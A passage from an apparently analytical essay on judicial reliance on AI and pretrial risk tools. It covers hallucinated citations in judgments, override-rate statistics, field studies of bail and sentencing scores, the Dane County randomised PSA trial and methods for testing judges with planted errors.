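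Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation, certainly for the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She did not ask him, because she considered it improper to discuss the matter with him without the parties. She thought he should explain himself to the body that regulates his conduct, and Milo reports that she decided to forward her judgment to the Legal Practice Council.

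She said that if she had been able to conclude that AI had generated the reasoning and that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that this breached the father's constitutional right to a fair public hearing. The other two judges considered the order correct and declined to discuss AI, so this was her own opinion, not the court's.

All three judges upheld the order that kept the children at their school. Opperman did so after re-examining the question using real authorities. The father therefore got a decision based on existing law, but the appeal did not establish who had done the reasoning in the original decision.

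India's Supreme Court is much stricter. Opperman quotes its July 2026 ruling that a judgment relying on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if those precedents did not affect the outcome. Under this rule, nobody has to prove who decided, but it can hurt a party who did nothing wrong. If the South African court had applied it, the mother could have lost a correct order in the middle of the school year because of citations her lawyers had not supplied.

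### Why errors are weak evidence of delegation

In both the Quebec and South African cases, the parties suspected AI because of mistakes in the text. Some mistakes are innocent, such as a tired judge copying the wrong page number, though a judge is unlikely to invent a case by accident. If a draft contains no mistakes, the parties may suspect nothing even if nobody examined it.

If the tenancy judge signs every draft unread, a better model that cuts the rate of false citations from 2% to 0.2% reduces the share of drafts containing a false citation that could expose her from about a third to about 4%, but she exercises no more control than before. Courts that detect delegation through false citations will therefore find less of it as tools improve, even if judges delegate just as much.

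### What logs and reasons can add

A court could collect better evidence while the judge works. A log can record when she opened the draft, which sources she consulted and when she signed. A version history can keep the assistant's text beside hers. In the Colombian case, such records could have shown whether the judge wrote his conclusion before he consulted ChatGPT. But the court would have had to keep them until the Constitutional Court ruled, 18 months after his judgment, and the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months.

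Logs are better evidence that a judge failed to examine a draft than that she examined it. If she opens a twelve-page draft at 9:02 and signs it at 9:03, she has not examined it. If she signs at 9:50, the log shows only that the draft was open for 48 minutes. The amount of editing is also weak evidence, since a judge may leave the text unchanged because she read it and agreed, or edit it heavily but change only the style. Judges who know that someone counts minutes and edits can also leave a file open without reading it and change a few words.

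A note of the judge's view, written before she sees the output, is more informative. In Carter's hearing, the recorded time of her provisional order helps show that she did not base it on the scores. In a tenancy case, she could write three lines on the likely result and her reasons before opening the draft. If the final judgment differs from her note, an appeal court can look for an explanation.

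Such records are sensitive because they contain the judge's first thoughts and doubts, and a court president could use them to monitor individual judges. A court could seal them and let appeal judges open them only when a party points to a concrete sign of delegation, such as an invented case. But a party would find no such sign in a flawless draft that nobody had examined. Random audits by other judges might catch some of these drafts. Neither method would reliably detect the use of a chatbot on a private phone. If Judge Neals's intern had pasted in research from ChatGPT, the court's log might have shown only new text.

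When a tool produces only a score, case-specific reasons are useful evidence that the reasoning is the judge's own. The PSA has no field for threats, so if the judge writes that Carter must stay away from the neighbour because he threatened him, that reason cannot have come from the PSA. A case-specific reason is weaker evidence in a tenancy judgment, because an AI assistant with access to the file could have written it. The tenant and an appeal court can still test whether the reason is sound, but they can't tell from the text whether it came from the judge or the assistant.

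The hearing can provide some of the missing evidence. If the judge asks the tenant when she sent the text message about the damp, and asks the landlord why he didn't treat it as written notice, both sides can see that the judge has engaged with the point. A recording would let an appeal court hear the exchange too. Even if the assistant suggested the questions, the judge would still have heard the answers herself.

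## Measuring how far judges follow the advice

A single judgment or recorded hearing rarely proves that a judge relied too heavily on a tool. Records of many cases provide better evidence, and they can matter in litigation. *Judging Risk*, a law review article on how judges use risk tools, describes a federal ruling against the cash-bail system of Harris County, Texas, on the ground that individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

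The override rate is the easiest figure to calculate from such records, but by itself it is very weak evidence of whether a judge was right to depart from the advice.

### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose two judges each decide 1,000 yes-or-no cases with the same tool, which is right in 700 of them. Judge A overrides 10% of the recommendations regardless of their merit. She turns 70 right answers into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into right ones, and ends with 660 right decisions. Judge B also overrides 100 recommendations, but 90 of her overrides correct an error, so she ends with 780 right decisions.

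| | A follows | A overrides | B follows | B overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right (700 cases) | 630 right decisions | 70 wrong | 690 right | 10 wrong |
| Tool wrong (300 cases) | 270 wrong decisions | 30 right | 210 wrong | 90 right |

For either judge,

right decisions = tool's right answers + errors corrected − right answers spoiled

so overriding improves on the tool only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Judge A would have done better to sign everything. The same table gives three more informative measures:

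| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of the tool's errors that she followed | 90% | 70% |
| Share of the tool's right answers that she overrode | 10% | 1.4% |
| Share of her overrides that were correct | 30% | 90% |

A high figure in the second row may indicate automation bias, and a high figure in the third may indicate algorithm aversion. Even Judge B follows 210 wrong recommendations, but this is a failing only if those files contained signs of a mistake that she should have noticed.

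The table also can't show whether the tool influenced a judge or she already agreed with it. Judge B followed the tool 900 times, but she might have reached most of those decisions without it. To find out, a court needs a record of her view before she saw the advice, such as the provisional order in Carter's hearing. Laboratory studies often record this. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Courts seldom have such records, so researchers have had to look for situations where the advice changed but the cases did not.

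### Kentucky: a large effect that faded

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. In 2011, the state recommended against money bail for lower-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the change, found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). Habit may not fully explain the reversal, because Kentucky stopped using its original scoring formula in mid-2013.

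The number of people who left jail changed much less. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac, writing for the American Constitution Society (2018), report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points, to 100%, if judges had followed the recommendation every time. One likely reason for the gap between 13 points and 4 is that some defendants would have paid their bail anyway. A judge who drops the payment for such a defendant follows the advice without changing whether the defendant is released.

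Kentucky also shows how much an override rate depends on the score cutoff officials choose. In Albright's data on about 131,000 cases, the new recommendation of leniency covered 90% of defendants, although judges had previously been lenient in only 32% of cases. The state recommended leniency for scores below 14, but it would have had to set the cutoff at 4 to match existing practice.

If lenient decisions for the defendants covered started near the overall 32%, the rise of about half took them to about 48%, so judges still overrode the recommendation around half the time. The policy had nevertheless changed roughly one decision in six, which the override rate alone would not show. If the line had been at 4, the same judges with the same habits would have appeared to follow the advice far more often.

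The average also does not show who benefited. Albright found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Individual judges may have treated the two groups differently, or judges in areas with more black defendants may have followed the advice less. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) attribute the increase in racial disparities found in early pretrial studies largely to regional differences in how much judges used the tools. If the disparity comes from differences between courthouses, a court that reviews each judge's record separately could miss it completely.

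### Virginia: judges with other aims than prediction

Stevenson and Doleac's paper is mainly about sentencing in Virginia. From July 2002, courts there scored the risk of people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A prosecutor or probation officer added up the points on a worksheet. The state set the cut-off to select the lowest-risk quarter of offenders, whose cover sheets had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", meaning probation or a shorter jail term.

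To measure the influence of that tick, Stevenson and Doleac compared people who scored just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were very similar in age, record and offence, so the recommendation most plausibly explains any sudden difference in their sentences. People just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

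Judges nevertheless followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases that had one. They had to justify in writing any sentence that did not comply with the guidelines, but the recommendation only added an option to the usual range, so a judge could impose an ordinary jail term without explaining why she had rejected the alternative.

The tool did not reduce incarceration overall. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones. Judges or prosecutors apparently treated an unticked box as a reason for severity, although the state had introduced the box to encourage leniency. An override table would not show this, because a case without a tick contains no recommendation to override. Reoffending did not fall either, and the scores' influence seemed to decline over time.

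Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes another study, of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which judges gave low-risk offenders much less jail time. Total incarceration could still have stayed the same if other offenders received more.

Some departures had more to do with leniency towards young people than with how well judges predicted reoffending. Being under 30 added 13 points to the Virginia risk score, while five or more earlier terms of adult incarceration added nine. Youth is a strong predictor of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because young people are less mature. After the tool was introduced, the chance of incarceration for people under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always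 followed the tool's advice.

A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score may therefore fully agree with the prediction. In the journal version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". This is a serious problem for filling in the two-by-two table for sentencing, because "right" can't be defined only by whether the person reoffended.

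Judges' other aims don't justify every departure from the tool's advice. The researchers found no clear change in racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. This was partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards black defendants with the same high scores.

Other departures may not have been the judge's choice. Most felony convictions in Virginia follow guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence in advance. Stevenson and Doleac also cite research suggesting that judges divert more low-risk offenders where a county offers an alternative such as mental health treatment. In the records, a judge who sends someone to jail because the nearest programme has no places looks the same as one who distrusts the score.

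### Which judges override well

Bail hearings have a narrower purpose, which makes it easier to tell whether a judge predicted well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the tool's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

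A judge may override the tool only because she wants to release more people, which doesn't make her a worse predictor. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again before the case ends. A judge who releases 83% of defendants is compared with a rule that releases the 83% with the lowest scores. A positive difference means the rule would have chosen better.

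Nobody knows what detained people would have done if released. But the city's rota assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used the misconduct rates of those judges' defendants to estimate the missing outcomes. Without these estimates, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool.

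On average, the misconduct rate among people released was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the tool's, or 24 more people per 1,000 released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool's advice at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The city thus had judges like Judge A and Judge B, and nobody could have told them apart by their override rates.

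The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. The weaker judges, for example, paid attention to out-of-state addresses. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, whereas the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money. The stronger judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups had about the same number of years of experience.

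In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) similarly found that overrides by officers who supervise offenders in the American federal system moved people between risk levels without improving prediction.

The city's procedure may have made its judges look worse than they would in a proper hearing. The judges usually decided from a written report before the defendant appeared by video. Hearings lasted less than five minutes and prosecutors almost never attended, so a judge had little chance to learn that a missed hearing attributed to the defendant was actually another man's.

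Money bail also complicates the measurement. Angelova and colleagues counted defendants who could not pay bail as detained, so some apparent overrides may be cases in which the judge set an amount she expected the defendant to afford.

The researchers say that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise, so a court could not rely on this method to find out which of its own judges override well. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases. At the published rates, she released around 50 people against the tool's advice and detained around 60 against it. The court can never observe whether those 60 would have committed misconduct if released. If 15 of the 50 people she released committed misconduct, that is 30%, but the true rate for such releases could easily be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. A court can learn something about its judges as a group from figures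 like these, but it should not use them to rank individual judges.

### Prison staff who rarely depart from the score

In Catalonia's prisons, by contrast, staff appear to disagree with the risk tool RisCanvi only rarely. The 3.2% disagreement rate comes only from Agudo and colleagues, but two other sources describe the same pattern. Staff do not have to agree with the tool, but their evaluation matches it in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, says that people seem to accept the evaluation by default in most cases.

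A low override rate is no more conclusive than a high one. Staff might follow a score because it is usually right, or because they would have reached the same conclusion anyway. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the Catalan tool, describes it as about as accurate as human experts but more lenient. If experts would be stricter on their own but accept nearly every score, the tool is probably changing some of their assessments. Since it is about as accurate as they are, these changes need not make the assessments worse on average.

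The evidence on RisCanvi's errors is too inconsistent to fill in the two-by-two table. Agudo and colleagues give a reoffending rate of 18% among inmates rated high-risk. The Eticas Foundation cites an official study in which 42.7% of prisoners with a high or medium risk of violence did not reoffend, so more than half did. That study covered 410 prisoners who had received temporary release in 2010, and it grouped risk levels differently. Staff who confirm a high rating are mostly wrong if the 18% figure is closer to the truth, and right somewhat more often than wrong if the official study's figure is closer.

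### Whether judges rely too much on scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" by judges. They point to frequent overrides, modest effects on decisions and the declining influence of the scores in Virginia, and think these findings should ease lawyers' fears of automation bias. The legal and interdisciplinary scholars they cite are more worried. The laboratory experiments on the timing of advice partly support this concern, because many participants abandoned a sound view after seeing a wrong rating.

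Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion describes average behaviour in the American field studies well. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia often ignored the advice. Most judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied would have predicted misconduct better if they had overridden the advice less often.

But a judge can override the tool too often and still rely on it too much in other cases. Judge A, for example, rejects 70 right recommendations and accepts 270 wrong ones. None of the three field studies counted how often judges showed automation bias, which means accepting a wrong recommendation when information in the case file should have led them to reject it. The closest evidence comes from the study of miscalculated sentencing guidelines, which found that the errors affected real sentences. Those guidelines are not AI, but many risk scores are also calculated by adding up points on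 a worksheet.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that their search was not exhaustive and that the good studies cover only a few tools, mostly in American settings. They want more research that follows overrides over time. More than half of the 22 field studies in an earlier review they discuss had a serious risk of bias. Their conclusion is best read as "nobody has shown that judges over-rely on risk scores", which is a weaker claim than "judges don't over-rely on risk scores".

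### What could reconcile the findings

Experience may partly explain why some people follow the advice more than others, but it can't be the full explanation. Judges have decided many similar cases and can fall back on habit, while someone recruited online for an experiment may have only the advice. Yet the laboratory participants who changed only 7% of their predictions were lay people, and the Catalan staff who almost always accept the score are professionals.

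The effort it takes to disagree may explain more. A Kentucky judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to an officer on the phone. A Virginia judge did not have to give a reason. A Catalan official who changes a rating needs a colleague to validate the change. Across these three systems, overrides were more common where disagreeing was easier. The systems also differ in their tools, tasks and staff, so this is a hypothesis. A court could test it, for example, by removing the validation step in some prisons and keeping it in others.

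A third explanation is selective adherence, in which people accept advice that fits what they already believe and ignore advice that doesn't. Esthappan's interviews suggest that judges use scores in this way to manage competing pressures. The racial patterns in Kentucky and Virginia are consistent with selective adherence but do not prove it.

Selective adherence can make a judge look independent while the tool reinforces her bias. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 100 black and 100 white defendants with identical scores, and the judge follows it for 60 of the black defendants and 40 of the white ones. Her override rate is 50%, which suggests that she neither trusts the tool blindly nor rejects its advice wholesale. But she has detained 50% more black defendants than white ones, and she can cite the score to support all 100 detentions.

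To notice this, a court has to compare override rates across groups at the same score and record the direction of each override. Judges' provisional decisions would help show whether the advice changed anything. If the judge had already wanted to detain those 100 people, the tool gave her a justification. If she had wanted to release some of them, the tool changed the result, and the court should check whether it did so equally for both groups.

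### Why drafts need their own measurements

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded software that generates legal documents from their review, and findings about risk scores may not apply to it. A judge who receives a score of 5 out of 6 must still hear the parties, choose the conditions and give reasons. A draft from the tenancy assistant can contain the facts, the law, the reasons and the order. Rejecting a draft also takes more work than rejecting a score, so judges who readily ignore scores might accept much more of a fluent draft.

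On the other hand, a judge might correct a draft more accurately than a score, because she can check a citation or a lease clause the same day but may wait months to learn whether a defendant returned to court. Evidence from bail hearings can't show which effect is stronger.

Even counting how often judges follow the advice is harder when the tool writes a draft. A judge who keeps the draft's result but rewrites its reasoning has neither followed nor overridden it, as Kentucky's records use those terms. A court could record separately whether judges keep the result, the findings of fact and the legal authorities. It could then plant errors in some drafts and record how many of the errors the judge corrects and how many correct passages she makes wrong.

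Suppose the court prepares 100 tenancy drafts from closed files and plants one error in each of 50 drafts. If the judge corrects 35 of the errors, she has followed the tool in 30% of the cases where it was wrong. If she also spoils a correct passage in five of the other 50 drafts, she has wrongly departed from the tool in 10% of the cases where it was right.

These rates would probably overstate how well she normally catches errors. A judge reads more carefully when she knows she is being tested, and finding an error in every second draft keeps her alert. In ordinary work, errors may be much rarer and she may have forty drafts to sign. Planting a few errors among real drafts would give a more realistic figure, but the court would then need a reliable way to remove any errors she missed before the judgment reached the tenant.

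## Testing whether judges with the tool decide better

To find out whether its judges decide better with a tool than without it, a court has to compare judges alone, judges with the tool and the tool alone on similar cases. It can't tell this just from how often judges override the tool.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the last digit of the case number determined whether the judge saw the defendant's PSA scores.

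### Why the comparison is difficult

As in the study of 62 bail judges, nobody knows what detained people would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe. If a court counted errors only among released people, a judge who detained nearly everyone would appear to make almost no errors.

The court also needs to define what counts as a wrong decision. New arrests are easy to count, but judges have other aims that arrests don't measure, as they did in Virginia.

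### How the Dane County trial worked

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the trial as the first real-world randomised test of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal cases. It ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In even-numbered cases, court staff gave the judge a printout with the three scores, a recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history. In odd-numbered cases, the software blocked printing. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence as cases came in, so prosecutors could not choose them.

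The judge mainly had to choose between a signature bond, where the defendant promises to return to court and pays nothing, and cash bail, where he has to deposit money before he can leave. The county's own version of the release matrix turned the scores into a recommendation for one or the other.

The judge was fairly well informed without the printout. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that each hearing lasted three to seven minutes and had a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The judge read a police officer's sworn account of the incident and could look up criminal records on a computer.

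Accounts of the trial differ on how many judges took part. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) write in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the same judge decided the cases in both groups. Greiner and colleagues report more precisely that Jason Hanson, a court commissioner, conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings. More than one judge therefore took part, but the trial mostly tested Hanson's decisions.

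Hanson liked the PSA and believed it improved his decisions. He told the researchers he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed hearings, new crimes or time in jail.

### How often the judge agreed with the recommendation

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year of the trial, about 40% of all those enrolled. They included only each person's first case, partly because a judge who had seen someone's printout before might remember it. Staff calculated the scores in every case, so the researchers could compare the judge's decision with the recommendation even when he had not seen it. An earlier version of the paper, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the counts:

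| | Printout withheld (943 cases) | Printout provided (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge and tool both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, tool cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, tool a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, and only that increase is evidence that the tool influenced him. With the printout, he imposed cash bail less often when the tool recommended a signature bond and more often when it recommended cash bail. These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall share of cash bail stayed at about 25%.

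### How to compare errors that nobody can see

Ben-Michael and colleagues define two kinds of error. In a failed release, a person gets a signature bond and then commits a new offence, as far as the records show. In a needless cash bail, the judge demands money from someone who would have committed no new offence on a signature bond. Needless cash bail is the hidden part, because nobody knows what that person would have done. But the researchers can still calculate whether it became more or less common:

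1. They count the failed releases in each group.
2. They count the successful releases, in which a person got a signature bond and had no new offence.
3. Because of the random assignment, both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no offence on a signature bond, apart from chance. Each of these people gets either a successful release or a needless cash bail.
4. If the share of successful releases is one percentage point higher in one group, its share of needless cash bail must therefore be one point lower.

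If both kinds of error count equally, this gives

change in errors = change in failed releases − change in successful releases

Imai and colleagues' table of outcomes contains the numbers for a simple version of this calculation:

| | Printout withheld | Printout provided | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed releases | 211 of 943 (22.38%) | 202 of 948 (21.31%) | −1.07 |
| Successful releases | 494 of 943 (52.39%) | 503 of 948 (53.06%) | +0.67 |
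| All errors | unknown | unknown | −1.74 |

The difference in error rates between the two groups can be estimated, even though the total error rate in each is unknown. The error rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower with the printout, which could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points lower to 5.5 points higher. For missed hearings, the same calculation gives an error rate 0.8 points higher with the printout.

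Comparing the judge with the tool alone is harder, because the tool never decided a case. Cases where the two agreed don't affect the comparison, because both were right or both were wrong. The researchers can see what the defendant did in the 195 cases where the judge chose a signature bond against the tool's recommendation, but not what the defendant would have done on a signature bond in the 89 cases where the tool recommended one and the judge imposed cash bail. They therefore calculate the result twice, first as if the judge had been right in all 89 cases and then as if the tool had been. The true difference lies between the two results, and data from the group with the printout narrow the range.

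### What the trial found

Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics and used slightly updated data. They found no significant difference in errors between decisions made with the printout and those made without it, either overall or for male, female, white or non-white defendants.

The tool alone would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while he imposed it in about 25%. The overall comparison depends on how bad a needless cash bail is relative to a failed release. When the two errors counted equally, the researchers could not tell whether the judge or the tool was better overall at predicting new offences, although the judge was clearly better for non-white defendants. He was also clearly better overall if a needless cash bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad. The tool was not clearly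 better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

They also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, a language model that is now well behind the best ones. It too would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge. This result is weak evidence of what a current model could do, especially one that could also read the police officer's account.

Ben-Michael and colleagues present these results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final analysis. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the full trial, which also had a longer follow-up. Decisions again moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, like Carter, 45% got a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people in the printout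 group had new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The scores may have done a poor job of separating riskier from less risky people in Dane County. Cash bail may also have had little effect on behaviour, as they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

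If that estimate is right, even a judge who predicted perfectly could hardly have lowered the number of new crimes by choosing between cash bail and a signature bond. Comparing errors is then a better test than counting crimes, because the judge gets credit for sparing someone who would not have offended from cash bail. But cash bail also counts as correct for someone who would have offended either way, even though it prevented nothing. This is because Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision only by what the person would have done on a signature bond, a limitation they acknowledge.

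The paper's main results concern new crimes, but a Wisconsin judge may set the amount of bail only as high as necessary to make the defendant return to court. Hanson focused mainly on the risk of a missed hearing. The researchers also left out other conditions of release. If Hanson had given Carter a signature bond and ordered him to stay away from his neighbour, they would have recorded only the signature bond.

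### What the null result says about oversight

The result shows that a judge's confidence in a tool is weak evidence that the tool helps. Hanson was sure that the tool improved his decisions, but neither analysis found a clear benefit. He did not ignore the printout, which changed some of his decisions. It may have made them better or worse, because the rough confidence interval includes both a fairly large improvement and a fairly large deterioration.

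With the printout in front of him, the judge still gave a signature bond to 162 of the 335 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail. An automatic system would have required cash from all of them, so his freedom to depart from the recommendation made the system less harsh. But this doesn't show that he chose the right 162. When the researchers analyzed the cases separately by recommendation, they found no sign that seeing the recommendation had made his departures from it more accurate.

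Several features of the trial could have hidden or distorted an effect. Hanson told the researchers that, as he got to know the PSA, he became better at guessing what it would have shown in cases without a printout. The more often he guessed correctly, the more alike the two groups became. The printout also combined scores with criminal history, so any benefit might not have come from the scores.

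The method also assumes that the printout affected defendants' behaviour only through the bail decision, and Greiner and colleagues describe two ways in which the assumption may have failed. Hanson usually mentioned the printout when he announced his decision in front of the defendant. When he referred someone for supervision without setting a level, the pretrial office followed the level on the printout if there was one and otherwise used its own judgment. If closer supervision prevented some offences, the calculation would wrongly count this as an effect of better bail decisions.

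The one clear change in Greiner and colleagues' interim analysis was that the type and amount of bail varied less in cases with the printout. This matters to a court that wants to treat similar defendants alike, even if the decisions are no more accurate. But a judge can be consistently wrong, so the court should measure consistency separately from errors.

The trial also varied only whether the judge had the tool, not how he used it, so it can't show whether he would have done better if, for example, he had entered a provisional decision before seeing the score. The large differences between judges in override studies suggest that other judges might also have got different results with the same printout.

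### The evidence from other courts

Most studies of risk tools have much weaker designs. Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues combined 22 studies covering about 1.4 million people in *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements* (2019). Slightly over half of the studies were of the juvenile system. Only one used random assignment, and 17 compared the same place before and after it introduced a tool.

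Across the studies with usable figures, the odds of detention or another restrictive placement were 37% lower with a tool (odds ratio 0.63). If 40% of defendants were detained without a tool, about 30% would be detained with one. The odds of reoffending were 15% lower with a tool.

When the researchers removed the 13 studies with a serious risk of bias, neither reduction was statistically significant. They rated the strength of the evidence that tools reduce restrictive placements as "Low", the third of four grades, and gave the evidence on reoffending the same rating. They found the evidence on violent reoffending insufficient.

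Before-and-after comparisons are risky because other things change at the same time. Imprisonment was already falling in the United States, and several places adopted a tool along with new alternatives to detention. The foundation behind the PSA reported less reoffending after courts adopted it, but Stevenson later attributed the apparent improvement to delays in processing cases. In Dane County, the court introduced text-message reminders of hearings during the trial. Researchers doing a before-and-after study might have attributed any fall in missed hearings to the PSA, but with random assignment the reminders were available to both groups.

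The review also addresses a different question from Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper. A court can detain fewer people by becoming more lenient, without predicting any better. Detaining fewer people may be a good reason to use a tool, but it doesn't show that judges make fewer errors with it.

### Providing the tool at random

A court that wants to run its own trial could assign cases by odd and even case numbers, as Dane County did, with a few changes. It should give judges the same checked criminal record in every case and randomise only the scores and the recommendation, so that any difference comes from the tool's advice and not from better records. Supervision staff should not see the advice in either group. The court should also include several judges and randomise cases within each judge's list, so that a lenient judge's cases don't end up mostly in one group.

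The main ethical objection to such tests is that chance affects people's freedom. In Dane County, about 13 in every 100 people with a new-arrest score of 5 had to pay cash bail because their case number was even. Defendants cannot avoid the hearing, and asking them for consent would be difficult while they wait to leave jail.

One argument for a trial is that a court that gives an untested tool to everyone is also experimenting on defendants, but learns much less. In the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024), Greiner argues that well-meant reforms sometimes have bad effects and that only credible testing can reveal them. The case for a trial holds only while there is real doubt about whether the tool helps, so a court should not randomise a tool it already knows to be faulty. A court that runs a trial should also have it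 independently reviewed for ethics, as Dane County's was, leave the judge free to decide either way, and set a level of harm at which the trial will stop.

The method assumes that defendants don't know whether the judge saw a score, so telling them about the tool conflicts with it. A court could announce publicly that a trial of the tool is under way and tell each defendant about the score after the case has ended. But where the law requires earlier notice, the court has to give it and should treat the results with more caution.

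The best time for such a trial is before the tool becomes routine. According to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), Dane County began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020, so it no longer had a comparison group. A court that already uses a tool in every case can still randomise an addition to it. The Access to Justice Lab (2018), the Harvard group behind the Dane County trial, planned to do this in Salt Lake County, where judges would receive defendants' interview responses alongside the PSA in randomly chosen cases. Another court could randomise whether judges must enter a provisional order before they see the score. This would test the oversight itself without anyone losing access to the tool.

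### Planting wrong recommendations in training cases

A court can also test judges on closed files in which some recommendations are deliberately wrong. If it treats new arrests as the correct answer in past bail cases, the selective labels problem returns, because outcomes exist only for people whom a judge released. A better approach is to plant a mistake that judges can detect from the file. In one version of Carter's file, for example, the score includes the missed hearing, but a document twenty pages later shows that the hearing was his namesake's. A judge who relies on that score has made an error, whatever Carter would have done after release.

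For each file, chance determines whether a judge sees the tool's recommendation. Experienced judges who don't take part agree beforehand on which decisions the file can support. Suppose the results look like this:

| Share of wrong decisions | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong | All cases if the tool is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 25% | 40% | 29.5% |
| Judge with tool | 10% | 65% | 26.5% |
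| Tool alone | 0% | 100% | 30% |

The judges in this example show serious automation bias, since the tool raises their error rate from 40% to 65% when it is wrong. They still do better with it overall than they or the tool would alone, because its good advice helps them in more cases than its bad advice harms them. The average alone would not reveal this bias, which the court could try to reduce, for instance by changing when the advice appears.

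The court also has to weight the results by how often the tool is wrong in practice. If the court planted mistakes in half the files and took a simple average, the tool would appear to raise the same judges' error rate from 32.5% to 37.5%.

Courts should not plant wrong recommendations in live bail cases, because a judge who misses the error could send someone to jail for a night, and that can't be undone. Training files avoid this risk, but the judges who take part also need protection. They should agree to the test, know that some recommendations are wrong without knowing which, and see the answers afterwards. If court leaders could use individual results in promotions, judges might reject good advice to avoid being caught by a planted error. As with planted errors in drafts, judges who know they are being tested may still do better than they would in real cases.

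### How many cases a test needs

Small tests can easily miss a useful improvement. Suppose judges make errors in 30% of training cases without a tool and the court wants to detect a fall to 25%. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, the number of cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

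The published analysis of the Dane County trial had fewer than 950 cases in each group. The full trial had more, probably around 2,400 per group, judging from Ben-Michael and colleagues' figure that the published analysis covered 40% of the cases.

But 1,250 is enough only if the court can mark every decision as right or wrong. In a bail trial, researchers have to infer changes in needless cash bail from the number of successful releases, which adds a lot of random variation. With outcomes like those in Dane County and no adjustment for defendants' characteristics, the numbers per group are roughly:

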